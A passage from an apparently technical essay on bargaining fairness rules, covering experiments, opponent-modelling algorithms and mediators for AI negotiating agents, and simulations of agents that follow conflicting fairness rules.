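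The division depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. According to Crawford's (2013) summary in *Behavioural Economics*, agreements stayed close to 50–50 when he didn't, but moved more than halfway towards equal expected winnings when he did, giving him more than 65 tickets on average.

Players could mention their prizes in messages, but a $20 player who alone knew both prizes usually didn't mention them. Many $5 players complained that they might be getting unfair terms, but without a figure for the other prize they couldn't say what fair terms would be, and most settled for half.

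Theories that look only at utilities could still explain why the split changes if people dislike unequal winnings, because learning the other player's prize would then change their utilities. A $5 player may well dislike being behind, but the $20 players knew that an even split of the tickets favoured them, and most were content to hide it. Crawford argues instead that people use shared ideas of fairness to coordinate. Both players want to avoid ending with nothing, so they look for a division that each expects the other to accept. Equal money is the most persuasive candidate if both can calculate it, and equal tickets is the next best.

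Having more than one candidate can make agreement harder. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of Roth and Murnighan's games that ended without a deal.

| Who knew both prizes | No deal, when both knew who knew | No deal, when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

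Disagreement was most common when the $5 player knew both prizes and his opponent didn't know that he knew. He had good grounds to ask for most of the tickets, but his opponent had little reason to believe him. Disagreement was not rare even in the best case, which fits poorly with the Nash rule, since the rule always selects a deal.

If expectations determine the division, experience should be able to change it. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with prizes of $10 and $40. For 15 games, some players unknowingly faced a computer programmed to hold out for either an even split of the tickets or an 80-20 split. They then played ten games against people from the same group, with each player's recent record on view. The groups kept settling on different terms, although the game was the same. A population of agents trained on one kind of bargaining could plausibly also settle on terms that reflect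 its history more than the agents' utilities.

An agent that wants an even split of something visible therefore has a reason to hide whatever would make that split look unfair. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* varied the information of buyers and sellers separately and found a similar pattern. With less information, people made lower offers, and the other side accepted more often.

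### When the buyer is short of money

So far the bargainers have had one thing to divide. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) had buyers and sellers negotiate both how much of a good the seller would produce and how much the buyer would pay. They compared the Nash rule with Kalai's proportional rule, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. When the parties have equal bargaining power, Kalai's rule is the egalitarian rule.

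The two rules give the same result when the buyer has plenty of money. Suppose q units are worth 4√q dollars to the buyer and cost the seller q dollars to make. The best quantity is 4 units, and at a total price of $6 each side gains $2. But if the buyer has only $3, he can't cover the seller's $4 cost of making 4 units, and the rules give different results.

| Rule | Units sold for $3 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
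|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 1.35 | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Nash | 1.64 | $2.12 | $1.36 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.66 | $2.16 | $1.34 |

This buyer gains more under the Nash rule with $3 in his pocket than with $6, so he has an incentive to bring only $3, which he wouldn't have under a rule of equal gains.

The experiment in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* first estimated bargaining power from buyers who had enough money, and found it to be one half. When buyers were short of money, the outcomes fit the proportional rule better than the Nash rule. Steinerberger cites the study as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but the study didn't test that rule. In the example above, the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal is even further from equal gains than the Nash deal. The study is better evidence for equal gains, at least where money gives both sides a common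 scale.

### Splitting the difference in real negotiations

Outside the laboratory, bargainers can rarely calculate equal gains, but they can see each other's offers. On eBay's Best Offer platform, a buyer can offer less than the listed price, and the seller can accept, reject or counter. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied bargaining over more than 25 million listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as models with full information predict.

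Some of the study's other patterns also fit standard theory. According to the summary in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, more patient buyers paid less and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. But in an earlier version of the study, Backus and colleagues also found that traders' offers tended to split the difference between the two sides' positions.

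In *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024) found the same habit outside eBay, in negotiations over used cars, insurance claims, homes, trade tariffs and auto-rickshaw rides, and on a TV game show. An offer halfway between the previous two was more likely to be accepted than other offers and less likely to make the other side walk away.

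Suppose the bicycle's seller has asked for $70 and the buyer has offered $50. Either could close the deal by accepting the other's price, but at $60 each does $10 better. Splitting the difference therefore gives them equal gains when each gain is measured from the other side's latest offer instead of from no deal. Both can check this without revealing a reservation price.

Keniston and colleagues give a related reason why traders might treat the last two offers as the limits of the surplus and so regard the midpoint as fair. They also show that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium when both sides have private information. It is one of many equilibria, so it looks more like a social norm than something rational bargainers must do.

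### How an extreme opening exploits the habit

The rule's weakness is that each side chooses its own offers. The seller's reservation price is still $40 and the buyer's is $80. If the pair always settles halfway between the opening offers, every extra dollar the seller asks for raises the price by 50 cents.

| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Midpoint | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
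| $70 | $50 | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| $100 | $50 | $75 | $35 | $5 |
| $115 | $50 | $82.50 | no deal | no deal |
| $100 | $20 | $60 | $20 | $20 |

More rounds reduce the advantage of opening high but don't remove it. If an opening ask of $70 meets a counteroffer of $50, and both sides then keep answering with the midpoint of the last two offers, the next offers are $60, $55 and $57.50, and the price settles near $56.67. That is a third of the opening ask plus two thirds of the counteroffer, so opening at $100 instead of $70 still raises the final price by $10.

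The risk shown in the table's third row may not stop a seller from opening high. Suppose buyers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and every buyer opens at half his limit, then accepts the midpoint if it is within his limit. A seller who opens at $60 sells to the 60% of buyers whose limits are above $40, and gains $4.50 on average, counting the buyers who don't buy. If she opens at $99, she sells to only 34% of buyers, but her average gain rises to $10.29. The buyers' average gain falls from $13.50 to about $4.30, and the total falls from $18 to about $14.60.

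A buyer can protect himself by answering an extreme price with an opposite extreme, as in the table's last row. But to choose the right counteroffer, he needs some idea of a reasonable price, and if he has that, he gains little from using the midpoint.

Some evidence suggests that people are vulnerable to this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), who found that opening offers predict final prices, and Green and Plunkett (2022), who trained neural-network agents on eBay records. Those agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. An agent that had only learned to copy the human habit of meeting halfway would be an easy opponent for them.

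With several goods, splitting the difference can also waste part of the surplus. In the swap of X and Y, suppose A proposes to take all of X and keep 3 units of Y, while B proposes to take all of Y and keep 7 units of X. Both proposals are efficient. The deal halfway between them leaves A with 6.5 units of X and 1.5 of Y, for gains of 17.5 to A and 12.5 to B. But if B took all of Y and kept 3.125 units of X, A would still gain 17.5 and B would gain 16.25. To find that deal, the agents need to know how each side values one good relative to the other, which they can't learn from the two proposals alone.

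## Tests of algorithms that estimate or do without the other side's utilities

A longer series of proposals reveals more about a side's utility than two proposals do. Negotiating programs often estimate the other side's utility from its offers, which researchers call opponent modelling. Two standard methods are to count how often the other side insists on each term and to update the probabilities of several guesses about its utility.

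### Counting concessions

A frequency model assumes that a party gives way less often on the things it cares about more. In the swap of X and Y, a simple version for agent A works like this:

1. Give both goods a starting weight of 0.5.
2. Compare each new offer from B with B's previous one. If B's demand for a good hasn't changed, add 0.1 to that good's weight.
3. Divide both weights by their sum.

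(If the issue is something like colour, where A doesn't know which option B prefers, the program also counts how often B asks for each option.)

Suppose B makes eleven offers. It always asks for all ten units of Y, but the amount of X it wants to keep falls from 7 units to 2 in steps of half a unit. After ten changes, the weight on Y has risen to 1.5 and the weight on X is still 0.5. The program therefore estimates that a unit of X is worth a third as much to B as a unit of Y. If B values a unit of Y at 3, the estimate for a unit of X is 1, but the true value is 2.

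A values X so highly that B concedes most efficiently by giving up X and keeping Y. B isn't bluffing, but the model wrongly treats these offers as evidence that B cares little about X. Another ten offers of the same kind would lower the estimate to a fifth. If the programmer had added 0.05 each time instead of 0.1, the original eleven offers would have put the estimate at a half. The model ranks the two goods correctly in every case, but its estimate of how much more B values one than the other depends heavily on an arbitrary setting.

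### What the error costs

A now uses its estimate to look for the Nash deal. If B keeps k units of X, A estimates that B gains 20 + k, when B really gains 10 + 2k. The product (30 − 4k)(20 + k) is largest at k = 0, so A proposes the full swap. A estimates that this deal gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 20, but B really gains only 10. The correct Nash deal would have given A 25 and B 12.5. B's acceptance won't correct A's estimate, because B still prefers the full swap to no trade.

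The same mistake affects the other rules differently.

| Rule | X that B keeps, correct estimate | X that B keeps, A's estimate | A's true gain | B's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | stays at 30 | stays at 10 |
| Nash | 1.25 | 0 | rises from 25 to 30 | falls from 12.5 to 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 0.63 | rises from 20 to 27.5 | falls from 15 to 11.3 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 2 | rises from 16.7 to 22 | falls from 16.7 to 14 |

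An error in the other direction helps B. If A thought B valued X at 2.5, B would keep 2.75 units under the Nash calculation, and the true gains would be 19 for A and 15.5 for B. An agent that knows its opponent is counting concessions therefore has a reason to hold on to X in its early offers, even if this means asking for less Y.

### Weighing several guesses

A Bayesian model starts with a list of possible values, a probability for each, and a theory of how B chooses its offers. Suppose A thinks that B values Y at 3 and X at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A also assumes that B starts by demanding nearly everything and gradually lowers its target, which is now about 70% of the utility B would get from owning all the goods.

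B then offers to take all the Y and keep 2 units of X. If B values X at 1, this offer gives it 32 out of a possible 40, or 80%. The share is 68% if B values X at 2, and 60% if it values X at 3. A multiplies the probability of each guess by how likely the offer would be if that guess were right, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table assumes that B's offers are normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

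| B's value for X | Offer's share of B's maximum | Probability if A expects a 70% target | Probability if A expects an 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 95% |
| 2 | 68% | 77% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 11% | less than 0.1% |

If A correctly models how B concedes, one offer from B raises the probability A assigns to the true value from 33% to 77%. But if A expects B to concede more slowly than it does, the same offer makes A almost certain of the wrong value, because A can't distinguish a generous offer by a party that cares about X from a tough offer by one that doesn't. More offers help only if A can also learn how fast B concedes.

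### Evidence from competitions

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has long pitted negotiating programs against each other. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) cite a 2017 overview of the contest and credit the contest with producing competitive agents for controlled negotiations over many rounds. They add that these older agents either had direct access to the opponent's utility function or estimated it through repeated interaction, so their methods don't suit a mediator who must propose a deal at once.

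Later work relies more on training. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) describes a neural network by Renting and colleagues that learned to negotiate by trial and error. The network matched standard programs without features designed for each subject of negotiation. Kwon and colleagues combined a language model with an explicit opponent model and a program that optimises offers. Their agent did well for its own side but walked away from a noticeable share of negotiations.

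These results are weak evidence of whether a program has estimated its opponent's utilities correctly. A program that rarely concedes can score well against opponents that concede readily, regardless of how it estimates their utilities. In the example, an agent that underestimates how much B values X earns more than one that estimates it correctly.

### Asking the principal

A mediator, or B's own agent, can instead ask B's principal what she prefers, which researchers call preference elicitation. Suppose the mediator knows only that X is worth less to her than Y. It could ask whether she would rather have two units of X or one of Y. She would choose the two units of X, so a unit of X is worth more than half a unit of Y to her. Each further question can halve the remaining range of possible values for X. The table shows the Nash deal if the mediator stops asking and uses the middle of the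 range.

| Questions answered | Value of a unit of X, in units of Y | X that B keeps | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.08 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 1.48 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.688 | 1.13 | 12.3 |
| Exact answer | 0.667 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

The third question reduces the error in B's gain from 1.0 to about 0.5, and the fourth reduces it to about 0.2. If the mediator thinks an improvement of 0.3 isn't worth the trouble of answering a fourth question, it should stop after three.

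Every deal in the table is efficient because B's ranking of the two goods is enough to identify the efficient deals. The extra precision only affects how the deal divides the gains. The Nash rule also requires asking about gambles to learn about attitudes to risk.

B's principal may not answer honestly, for the reasons given in the section on hidden reservation prices. If she claimed that a unit of X was worth 0.9 units of Y, B would keep 3.19 units and gain 16.4. A private interview by her own agent, as in the field experiments described later, avoids this problem, but the agent then has to decide what to tell the other side.

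### A mediator that sees only directions

People may find it easier to say how they would like to change a proposal than to rate it with a number. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator who knows only each party's preferred direction of change at any proposal. It proves that this information isn't enough, in general, to find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky deal.

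In their counterexample, the parties choose a number from 0 to 1, which could stand for a delivery date between today and the end of the month. Party 1 wants 0 and party 2 wants 1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred date, or 1 if they fail to agree. Both rules then choose 0.5. If party 1's loss is the fourth power of the distance instead, the Nash rule chooses about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 0.62. But in both cases party 1 prefers the earlier of any two dates and party 2 the later, so the mediator can't tell the cases apart.

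In Gupta and colleagues' method, the mediator multiplies each party's direction by the distance from the current proposal to that party's favourite outcome, then adds the results. This gives more weight to the party that is further from what it wants. With equal weights, the two directions in this example would cancel at any date between the parties' favourites, and the talks would end where they started. From a starting date of 0.2, party 2's direction has a weight of 0.8 and party 1's has a weight of 0.2. If the mediator moves the date by a quarter of the difference each time, the next proposals are 0.35, 0.43 and 0.46, and they approach 0.5.

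Any point where this procedure settles passes a local test of efficiency. Such a point is fully efficient if the parties' losses curve upwards everywhere. The procedure always converges if the losses meet somewhat stronger conditions and the step sizes are suitable. Changing a party's utility scale has no effect as long as its ranking of outcomes stays the same.

The proof doesn't cover the swap of X and Y, because it assumes that efficient deals lie inside the space of possible deals, not on its border. A version of the procedure that prevents either party's holdings from falling below zero would end at the full swap. Because the procedure doesn't use disagreement payoffs, it would end there even if B had an outside offer worth 35 and the full swap were worth only 30 to B. Someone would have to check separately that both parties are willing to sign.

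Gupta and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, ten agents chose positions on a plane. When the researchers distorted the costs of half the agents without changing their rankings, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes shifted in favour of those agents, while the direction-based outcome still balanced the two groups.

In the other test, ten simulated investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk shared a fund of 5 to 50 stocks. At every step, the mediator estimated each investor's preferred direction by asking them 1 to 10,000 questions about which of two portfolios they preferred. More questions brought the result closer to the one obtained with exact directions, and larger portfolios needed more questions. Even with far fewer questions than stocks, the median result was closer to the exact-direction result than the starting portfolio was.

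This is useful evidence on the trade-off between the number of questions and accuracy, but people would not answer nearly this many questions. With 100 questions per investor at each of 50 steps, ten investors would answer 50,000 in total. Software could answer for them, but it would first have to learn what they want.

The method protects against exaggerated numbers, but not against lies about what a party wants. If party 2's favourite date is 0.8 and it reports this truthfully, the procedure settles at 0.4. If it claims to want 1, the procedure settles at 0.5, which party 2 prefers. With several goods, the outcome can also depend on the units of measurement, because the mediator compares distances, and measuring one good in grams instead of kilograms would change those distances. The method therefore partly replaces the problem of comparing utilities with one of comparing quantities.

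### An arbitrator who makes the parties back their claims

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) designs a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know the parties' utilities, though the parties must know each other's. The procedure is meant to implement the relative utilitarian rule, which measures each party's gain as a share of its largest possible gain and picks the outcome with the highest total. In the earlier example, this rule selects the full swap of X and Y, with scores of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B.

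Peitler argues for the relative utilitarian rule by considering how a consistent arbitrator would treat a coin toss. If two parties want the same indivisible item, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules recommend tossing a coin for it. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Peitler's rule treats giving the item to either party as equally good. Many people would still think the toss fairer, and Peitler replies that they may value a public procedure that treats them alike rather than randomness itself. That reply seems reasonable for an arbitrator with many cases, but it offers little to a party that bargains once and gets nothing.

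With two parties, the procedure works as follows:

- Each party proposes a deal and a score between 0 and 1 for each side, which claims how good the deal is for that side.
- If the proposals and scores are identical, the arbitrator carries out the deal.
- If they differ but have the same total score, there is no deal.
- Otherwise the arbitrator tests the proposal with the higher total. The other party decides first whether to accept it, and then the proposer decides.
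- A party that rejects the proposal gets to choose any deal it likes, with a probability equal to its own score in that proposal. If it isn't lucky, there is no deal.

Suppose A proposes the full swap with the correct scores, which total 1.3. B would prefer the Nash deal, but that deal's true scores are 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, a total of 1.25, so B must exaggerate to have it tested. B gains nothing by exaggerating either score. If it claims 0.85 for A, A will reject, because an 85% chance of A's favourite deal is worth more to A than the 0.75 it would get from the Nash deal. If B claims 0.6 for itself, A will foresee that B would later reject the proposal for a 60% chance of B's own favourite deal, so A will reject first.

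Peitler proves that, under two conditions that the example meets, the only equilibrium outcomes are deals that the relative utilitarian rule selects and that benefit everyone. The result is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and it depends on the parties knowing each other's utilities. Suppose A still thinks that B values X at 1. A proposes the full swap with scores of 0.82 for itself and 0.73 for B, while B proposes the same deal with the correct scores. A's total is higher, so the arbitrator tests A's proposal. B rejects it for a 73% chance of its own favourite deal, and A gains nothing whether or not B gets that deal. In the Nash calculation, A gained an extra 5 from the same error.

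The arbitrator must also be able to stop the parties from reopening talks after a rejection. Otherwise, the threat that deters them from making false claims is weaker.

### Mediating the choice of negotiator

A platform may have more influence over which AI models people use than over the deals those models make. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of model as a separate game. In one of their invented examples, a tool that looks up market prices helps a negotiator claim a larger share. The tool's buyer gains, but by less than the extra cost and the other side's loss together, so banning the tool raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47.

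They also use results from GLEE, a benchmark of economic games between language models, to estimate the average payoffs for every pairing of 13 models. If each side chooses its model to maximise its own payoff, the two sides settle on different versions of Claude, with a combined payoff of about 0.073. The mediator can then intervene in two ways:

- It can limit both sides to a selection of Gemini models, which raises the combined payoff by about 11%. One older Gemini model has to be off the list, because it would create another equilibrium with a lower payoff than the original.
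- It can recommend a pair of models and offer each side a voucher if both follow the recommendation. This raises the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total.

The mediator needs only the average payoffs from past games, not any principal's reservation price. It adds the two sides' payoffs together, though, so they must be on a common scale. The figures were calculated from recorded games, not measured on a platform that tried the policy, and newer models have since replaced those in the data. Principals don't report valuations, so they can't misreport them, but one whose situation differs from the benchmark average could be better off ignoring the advice. A platform that sells the recommended models would also have a conflict of interest.

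### Steering a generated proposal

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into something that resembles its training data through a series of small corrections. Singh and colleagues trained one to produce a pair of utilities for two negotiators from each side's disagreement payoff, budget and priority weight. In the last part of the process, extra corrections push the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from outcomes that leave either side worse off than no deal.

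They proved that a strong enough correction brings the result into the range that both sides would accept. Convergence to the Nash outcome requires stronger assumptions, including a perfectly trained network. They tested the model on synthetic negotiations and on two datasets of human negotiations, CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and in Deal or No Deal they divide books, hats and balls. The table gives the average product of the two sides' gains as a share of the average under the Nash rule.

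| Data | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 24.3% | 99.5% |
| CaSiNo | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5% | 88.7% |

Every steered result also gave both sides at least their disagreement payoffs. If both sides fell short by the same proportion, a result with 54% of the Nash product would give each side about 74% of its Nash gain.

There are three reasons to read these figures cautiously. The researchers chose the steering settings by comparing results on the test data, which tends to inflate the final scores. The steering also confines every result to the same quarter circle of possible utilities, whatever the goods are. Finally, a network that imitated human deals scored 0.03% on CaSiNo. If that score reflected how people bargain, each side would typically get less than 2% of its Nash gain, which is hard to believe of people who had agreed to a deal. A problem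 with the network or with how the study scaled utilities seems more likely.

The model also treats disagreement payoffs and priorities as known, not partly observable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave uncertainty about them to later work. They didn't test false inputs, but a party that overstated its disagreement payoff would shift the Nash target in its own favour, as in the earlier example of B's invented offer.

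Singh's separate model uses the text of the negotiation as well as the parties' declared values. It aims to give each party a utility above its disagreement payoff, keep the two utilities nearly equal, and give each party a "security level". With three items, the security level is the value of a party's two favourites. The model first generates a pair of utilities and then searches for the division of items whose utilities come closest to that pair.

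On CaSiNo, the reported shortfall from the security levels was 0.008 for the model and 0.397 for the Nash rule, but these figures aren't comparable because the model's describes generated utilities and the Nash rule's describes real divisions. Each side's utility for all three items adds up to 1, so its two favourites are worth at least 0.67 to it, and the two security levels total at least 1.33. The model's actual divisions gave the two sides a combined utility of 1.07 on average, so the true shortfall averaged at least 0.26. Three items can be divided in only eight ways, so a mediator with the declared values could check them all.

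It matters more here whether the conversation can correct a false declaration. Including the dialogue brought no clear improvement in the two human collections. Singh then built an artificial test in which parties sometimes swapped their top two preferences in their declarations, while the dialogue still contained the true order. Combined true utility was 0.008 to 0.015 higher for the model with dialogue than for the model without it. But the model with dialogue had an advantage even when nobody misreported, and the advantage didn't grow steadily as more parties misreported, so this is weak evidence that it detected false declarations. The test also assumed that a party who lies in its declaration tells the truth in conversation, although it would have good reason to repeat the lie.

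## Models and simulations of agents that follow different fairness rules

Two honest agents that know each other's utilities exactly can still fail to trade if they follow different fairness rules. Suppose that in the swap of X and Y, A follows the Nash rule and B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. A insists on its Nash gain of 25, and B insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky gain of 15. If A gains 25, B can gain at most 12.5, and if B gains 15, A can gain at most 20. No deal meets both demands, so neither agent gains anything.

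Different rules don't always prevent a deal. If A followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, A would ask for 20 and B for 12.5, and any deal in which B keeps between 1.25 and 2.5 units of X would satisfy them both. Talks fail when each agent follows the rule that favours its own principal, as seems likely if the principals choose the rules.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. They consider companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule. The companies may not realise that they have chosen one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that a developer who sets a learning algorithm to maximise the product of gains, instead of equalising each side's share of its largest gain, has chosen an axiom as well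 as an optimisation method. The developer must also choose what each agent gets if cooperation fails, but usually leaves this choice implicit.

### Simulated agents that clash

In the simplest of Stastny and colleagues' simulations, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

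The utilitarian rule selects Bach, for a total of 5, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. A coin toss that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The Nash rule selects the coin toss because the product of these payoffs, 4.5, is the largest possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects it, because each player gets 75% of their maximum payoff. The rules conflict here because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial rule would recommend a fair coin toss.

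The researchers also built a more complicated game in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. The pair earns the most in total by always taking the cooperation coin, but one player benefits more from it than the other. A rule that takes inequality into account would therefore sometimes let the worse-off player take a disagreement coin.

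They trained agents with two kinds of algorithm:

- Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts an agent's behaviour while allowing for how the other agent will learn in response. The programmer doesn't specify a fairness rule.
- Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns to cooperate according to a rule that the programmer specifies. It also learns how to punish, and does so when the other agent departs from that rule.

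Agents trained together usually cooperated. Agents from separate training runs still cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the two games with several efficient outcomes, cooperation between these agents fell slightly when they followed the same fairness rule and sharply when they followed different ones.

LOLA agents were given no fairness rules in the Bach or Stravinsky game, but some pairs learned to settle on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Agents from different pairs therefore often failed to coordinate. This suggests that two developers could produce incompatible agents even if neither had a view about fairness.

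### Agents that switch rules

In the Bach or Stravinsky game, tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to an opponent that followed a different rule. In the coin game, they sometimes mistook such an opponent for a cheat and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave the agent a list of acceptable rules. When it detects that the other agent is following another rule on the list, it picks its own rule again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed rules.

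The table shows scores for the coin game with several efficient outcomes. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and 1 means that the pair did as well as possible under at least one of the two rules. The scores are not the percentage of games in which the agents cooperated. The "inequality-averse" rule adds up the players' rewards and subtracts a penalty for differences between those rewards.

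| Player 1's rules | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When a utilitarian player 1 met an inequality-averse player 2, the score was only 0.12. It rose to 0.69 if player 2 could switch and to 0.91 if player 1 could. With the rules reversed, the score was 0.92 without any switching. This is probably because player 1 benefits more from the cooperation coins, so an inequality-averse player 2 takes some disagreement coins and a utilitarian player 1 punishes it. When the rules are reversed, player 2 doesn't take these coins, though player 1 would tolerate it. A conflict between rules may therefore do little harm if each agent's rule favours the other side, as in the swap of X and Y.

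Switching also worked in the Bach or Stravinsky game as long as the two agents' lists had a rule in common. If both agents accept the same two rules and choose again at random after each clash, they match half the time and waste one round on average. With ten rules, they would waste nine rounds on average. An agent with a long list would do better to try the rules that its opponent is most likely to follow.

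These experiments show that the problem can arise and that a simple remedy can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would arise among real negotiators. The researchers chose games that bring out the conflict, and they discarded some training runs, including ones in which an agent trained on the utilitarian rule learned the egalitarian outcome.

### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts only its favourite rule can exploit one that accepts several. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, if player 2 refuses to choose anything but Stravinsky, a flexible player 1 ends up choosing it too and gets 2 per round instead of the 4 it would get if both chose Bach. If player 1 also refused to switch, both would get nothing.

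Whether a player does better by being stubborn depends on how many opponents are stubborn. Suppose two flexible players end up at Bach half the time, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, ignoring the few rounds they waste. A stubborn player 1 gets 4 against a flexible opponent and 0 against a stubborn one, while a flexible player 1 gets 3 and 2. Player 1 therefore does better by being stubborn if fewer than a third of opponents are stubborn, and the same is true for player 2. The players still have opposing interests, but now over who should be flexible rather than which music to choose.

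Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how well agents can do against other rules without becoming exploitable. In the swap of X and Y, A gains 20 if both agents follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If neither agent could do better by changing its behaviour, then A can gain at most 20 by following the Nash rule against the same B. By the same argument, B can gain at most 12.5 from an A that follows the Nash rule. An agent that lets its opponent exceed these limits gives the opponent a reason to abandon the agreed rule.

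The agents may also do much worse than this limit. If each permanently punishes the other for any departure from its own rule, both can end up with no more than they could secure against an opponent trying to harm them.

### When the rewards are hidden too

All the agents in these simulations knew each other's rewards. The tit-for-tat agents needed this information in training and in play, because they had to work out what an opponent would do under each rule. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that real principals may have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly.

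Without this knowledge, an agent can't easily tell a different rule from a different utility. Suppose B demands to keep 2.5 units of X. A could explain this in at least four ways:

- B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and has no outside offer.
- B follows the Nash rule, as A does, but has an outside offer worth 25 instead of its original 20.
- B follows the egalitarian rule, and its utilities are a third larger than A thinks.
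- B follows no rule and is bluffing.

If B has an outside offer, A doesn't need to switch rules, because the Nash rule already supports B's demand once A knows about the offer. If B is bluffing, switching rules rewards the bluff. The same confusion could arise by accident if two developers both use the Nash rule but make different assumptions about what B gets if talks fail.

More recent experiments tend to study hidden utilities or conflicting principles, but not both. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small language models in six negotiation settings, some with private item values and others with private price limits. It rewards each agent for its own outcome, so it doesn't test a clash between fairness rules. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents negotiate how to allocate scarce hospital resources among patients, and no allocation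 satisfies every ethical principle. One agent receives documents containing ethical rules, while the other receives biased material or no such guidance. These agents disagree about principles but don't bargain over private gains, so it is unclear whether rule-switching would work as well for agents that have to infer each other's utilities.

### Letting neither side profit from its own rule

In a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that an agent could accept a deal it considers unfair as long as the other side doesn't profit from the unfairness. In his example, two players can get 12 each if they cooperate or 8 each if they don't. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks it should get 13 and you 11. If you accept those terms,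 you give other players a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and the other player 11, because the other player would have got 12 by accepting your terms.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each side should get what the other considers fair for it. In the swap of X and Y, A would gain 20 (its gain under B's rule) and B would gain 12.5 (its gain under A's rule). These are the most that Stastny and colleagues' limit allows. The agents could achieve these gains on average with a lottery that picks the Nash deal 40% of the time, the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal 50% of the time and no deal 10% of the time. The result isn't efficient, since B could have gained 15 without reducing A's gain, but it is far better for both than no trade.

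Under Armstrong's proposal, A neither gains nor loses by exaggerating what it deserves. If A claimed to follow the utilitarian rule, it would still get 20, but B's gain would fall from 12.5 to 10. Another commenter worried about agents that harm others whenever they lose nothing by it, and argued that Yudkowsky's version is safer because an agent loses a little with each step away from fairness.

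*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns this into a formal procedure. Each agent has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is in every agent's fair set, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for every agent. The post proves that the fair sets overlap if, roughly, each agent always has a response it considers fair to itself, whatever the others do, and these responses don't jump abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly.

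Suppose A reduces what it will let B gain by 0.1 for every unit that A falls short of 25, and B does the same to A for every unit that B falls short of 15. The best outcome acceptable to both gives A about 19.7 and B about 12.0. If A claims to follow the utilitarian rule, its own gain falls to 19.4 and B's falls to 8.9. This discourages A from exaggerating, but A's loss is small compared with B's. A steeper reduction would deter A more strongly but would also waste more when the agents honestly disagree.

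Yudkowsky also warned that an agent must consider the other side's alternatives. A buyer who gets only half the goods at an unfairly low price loses nothing if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

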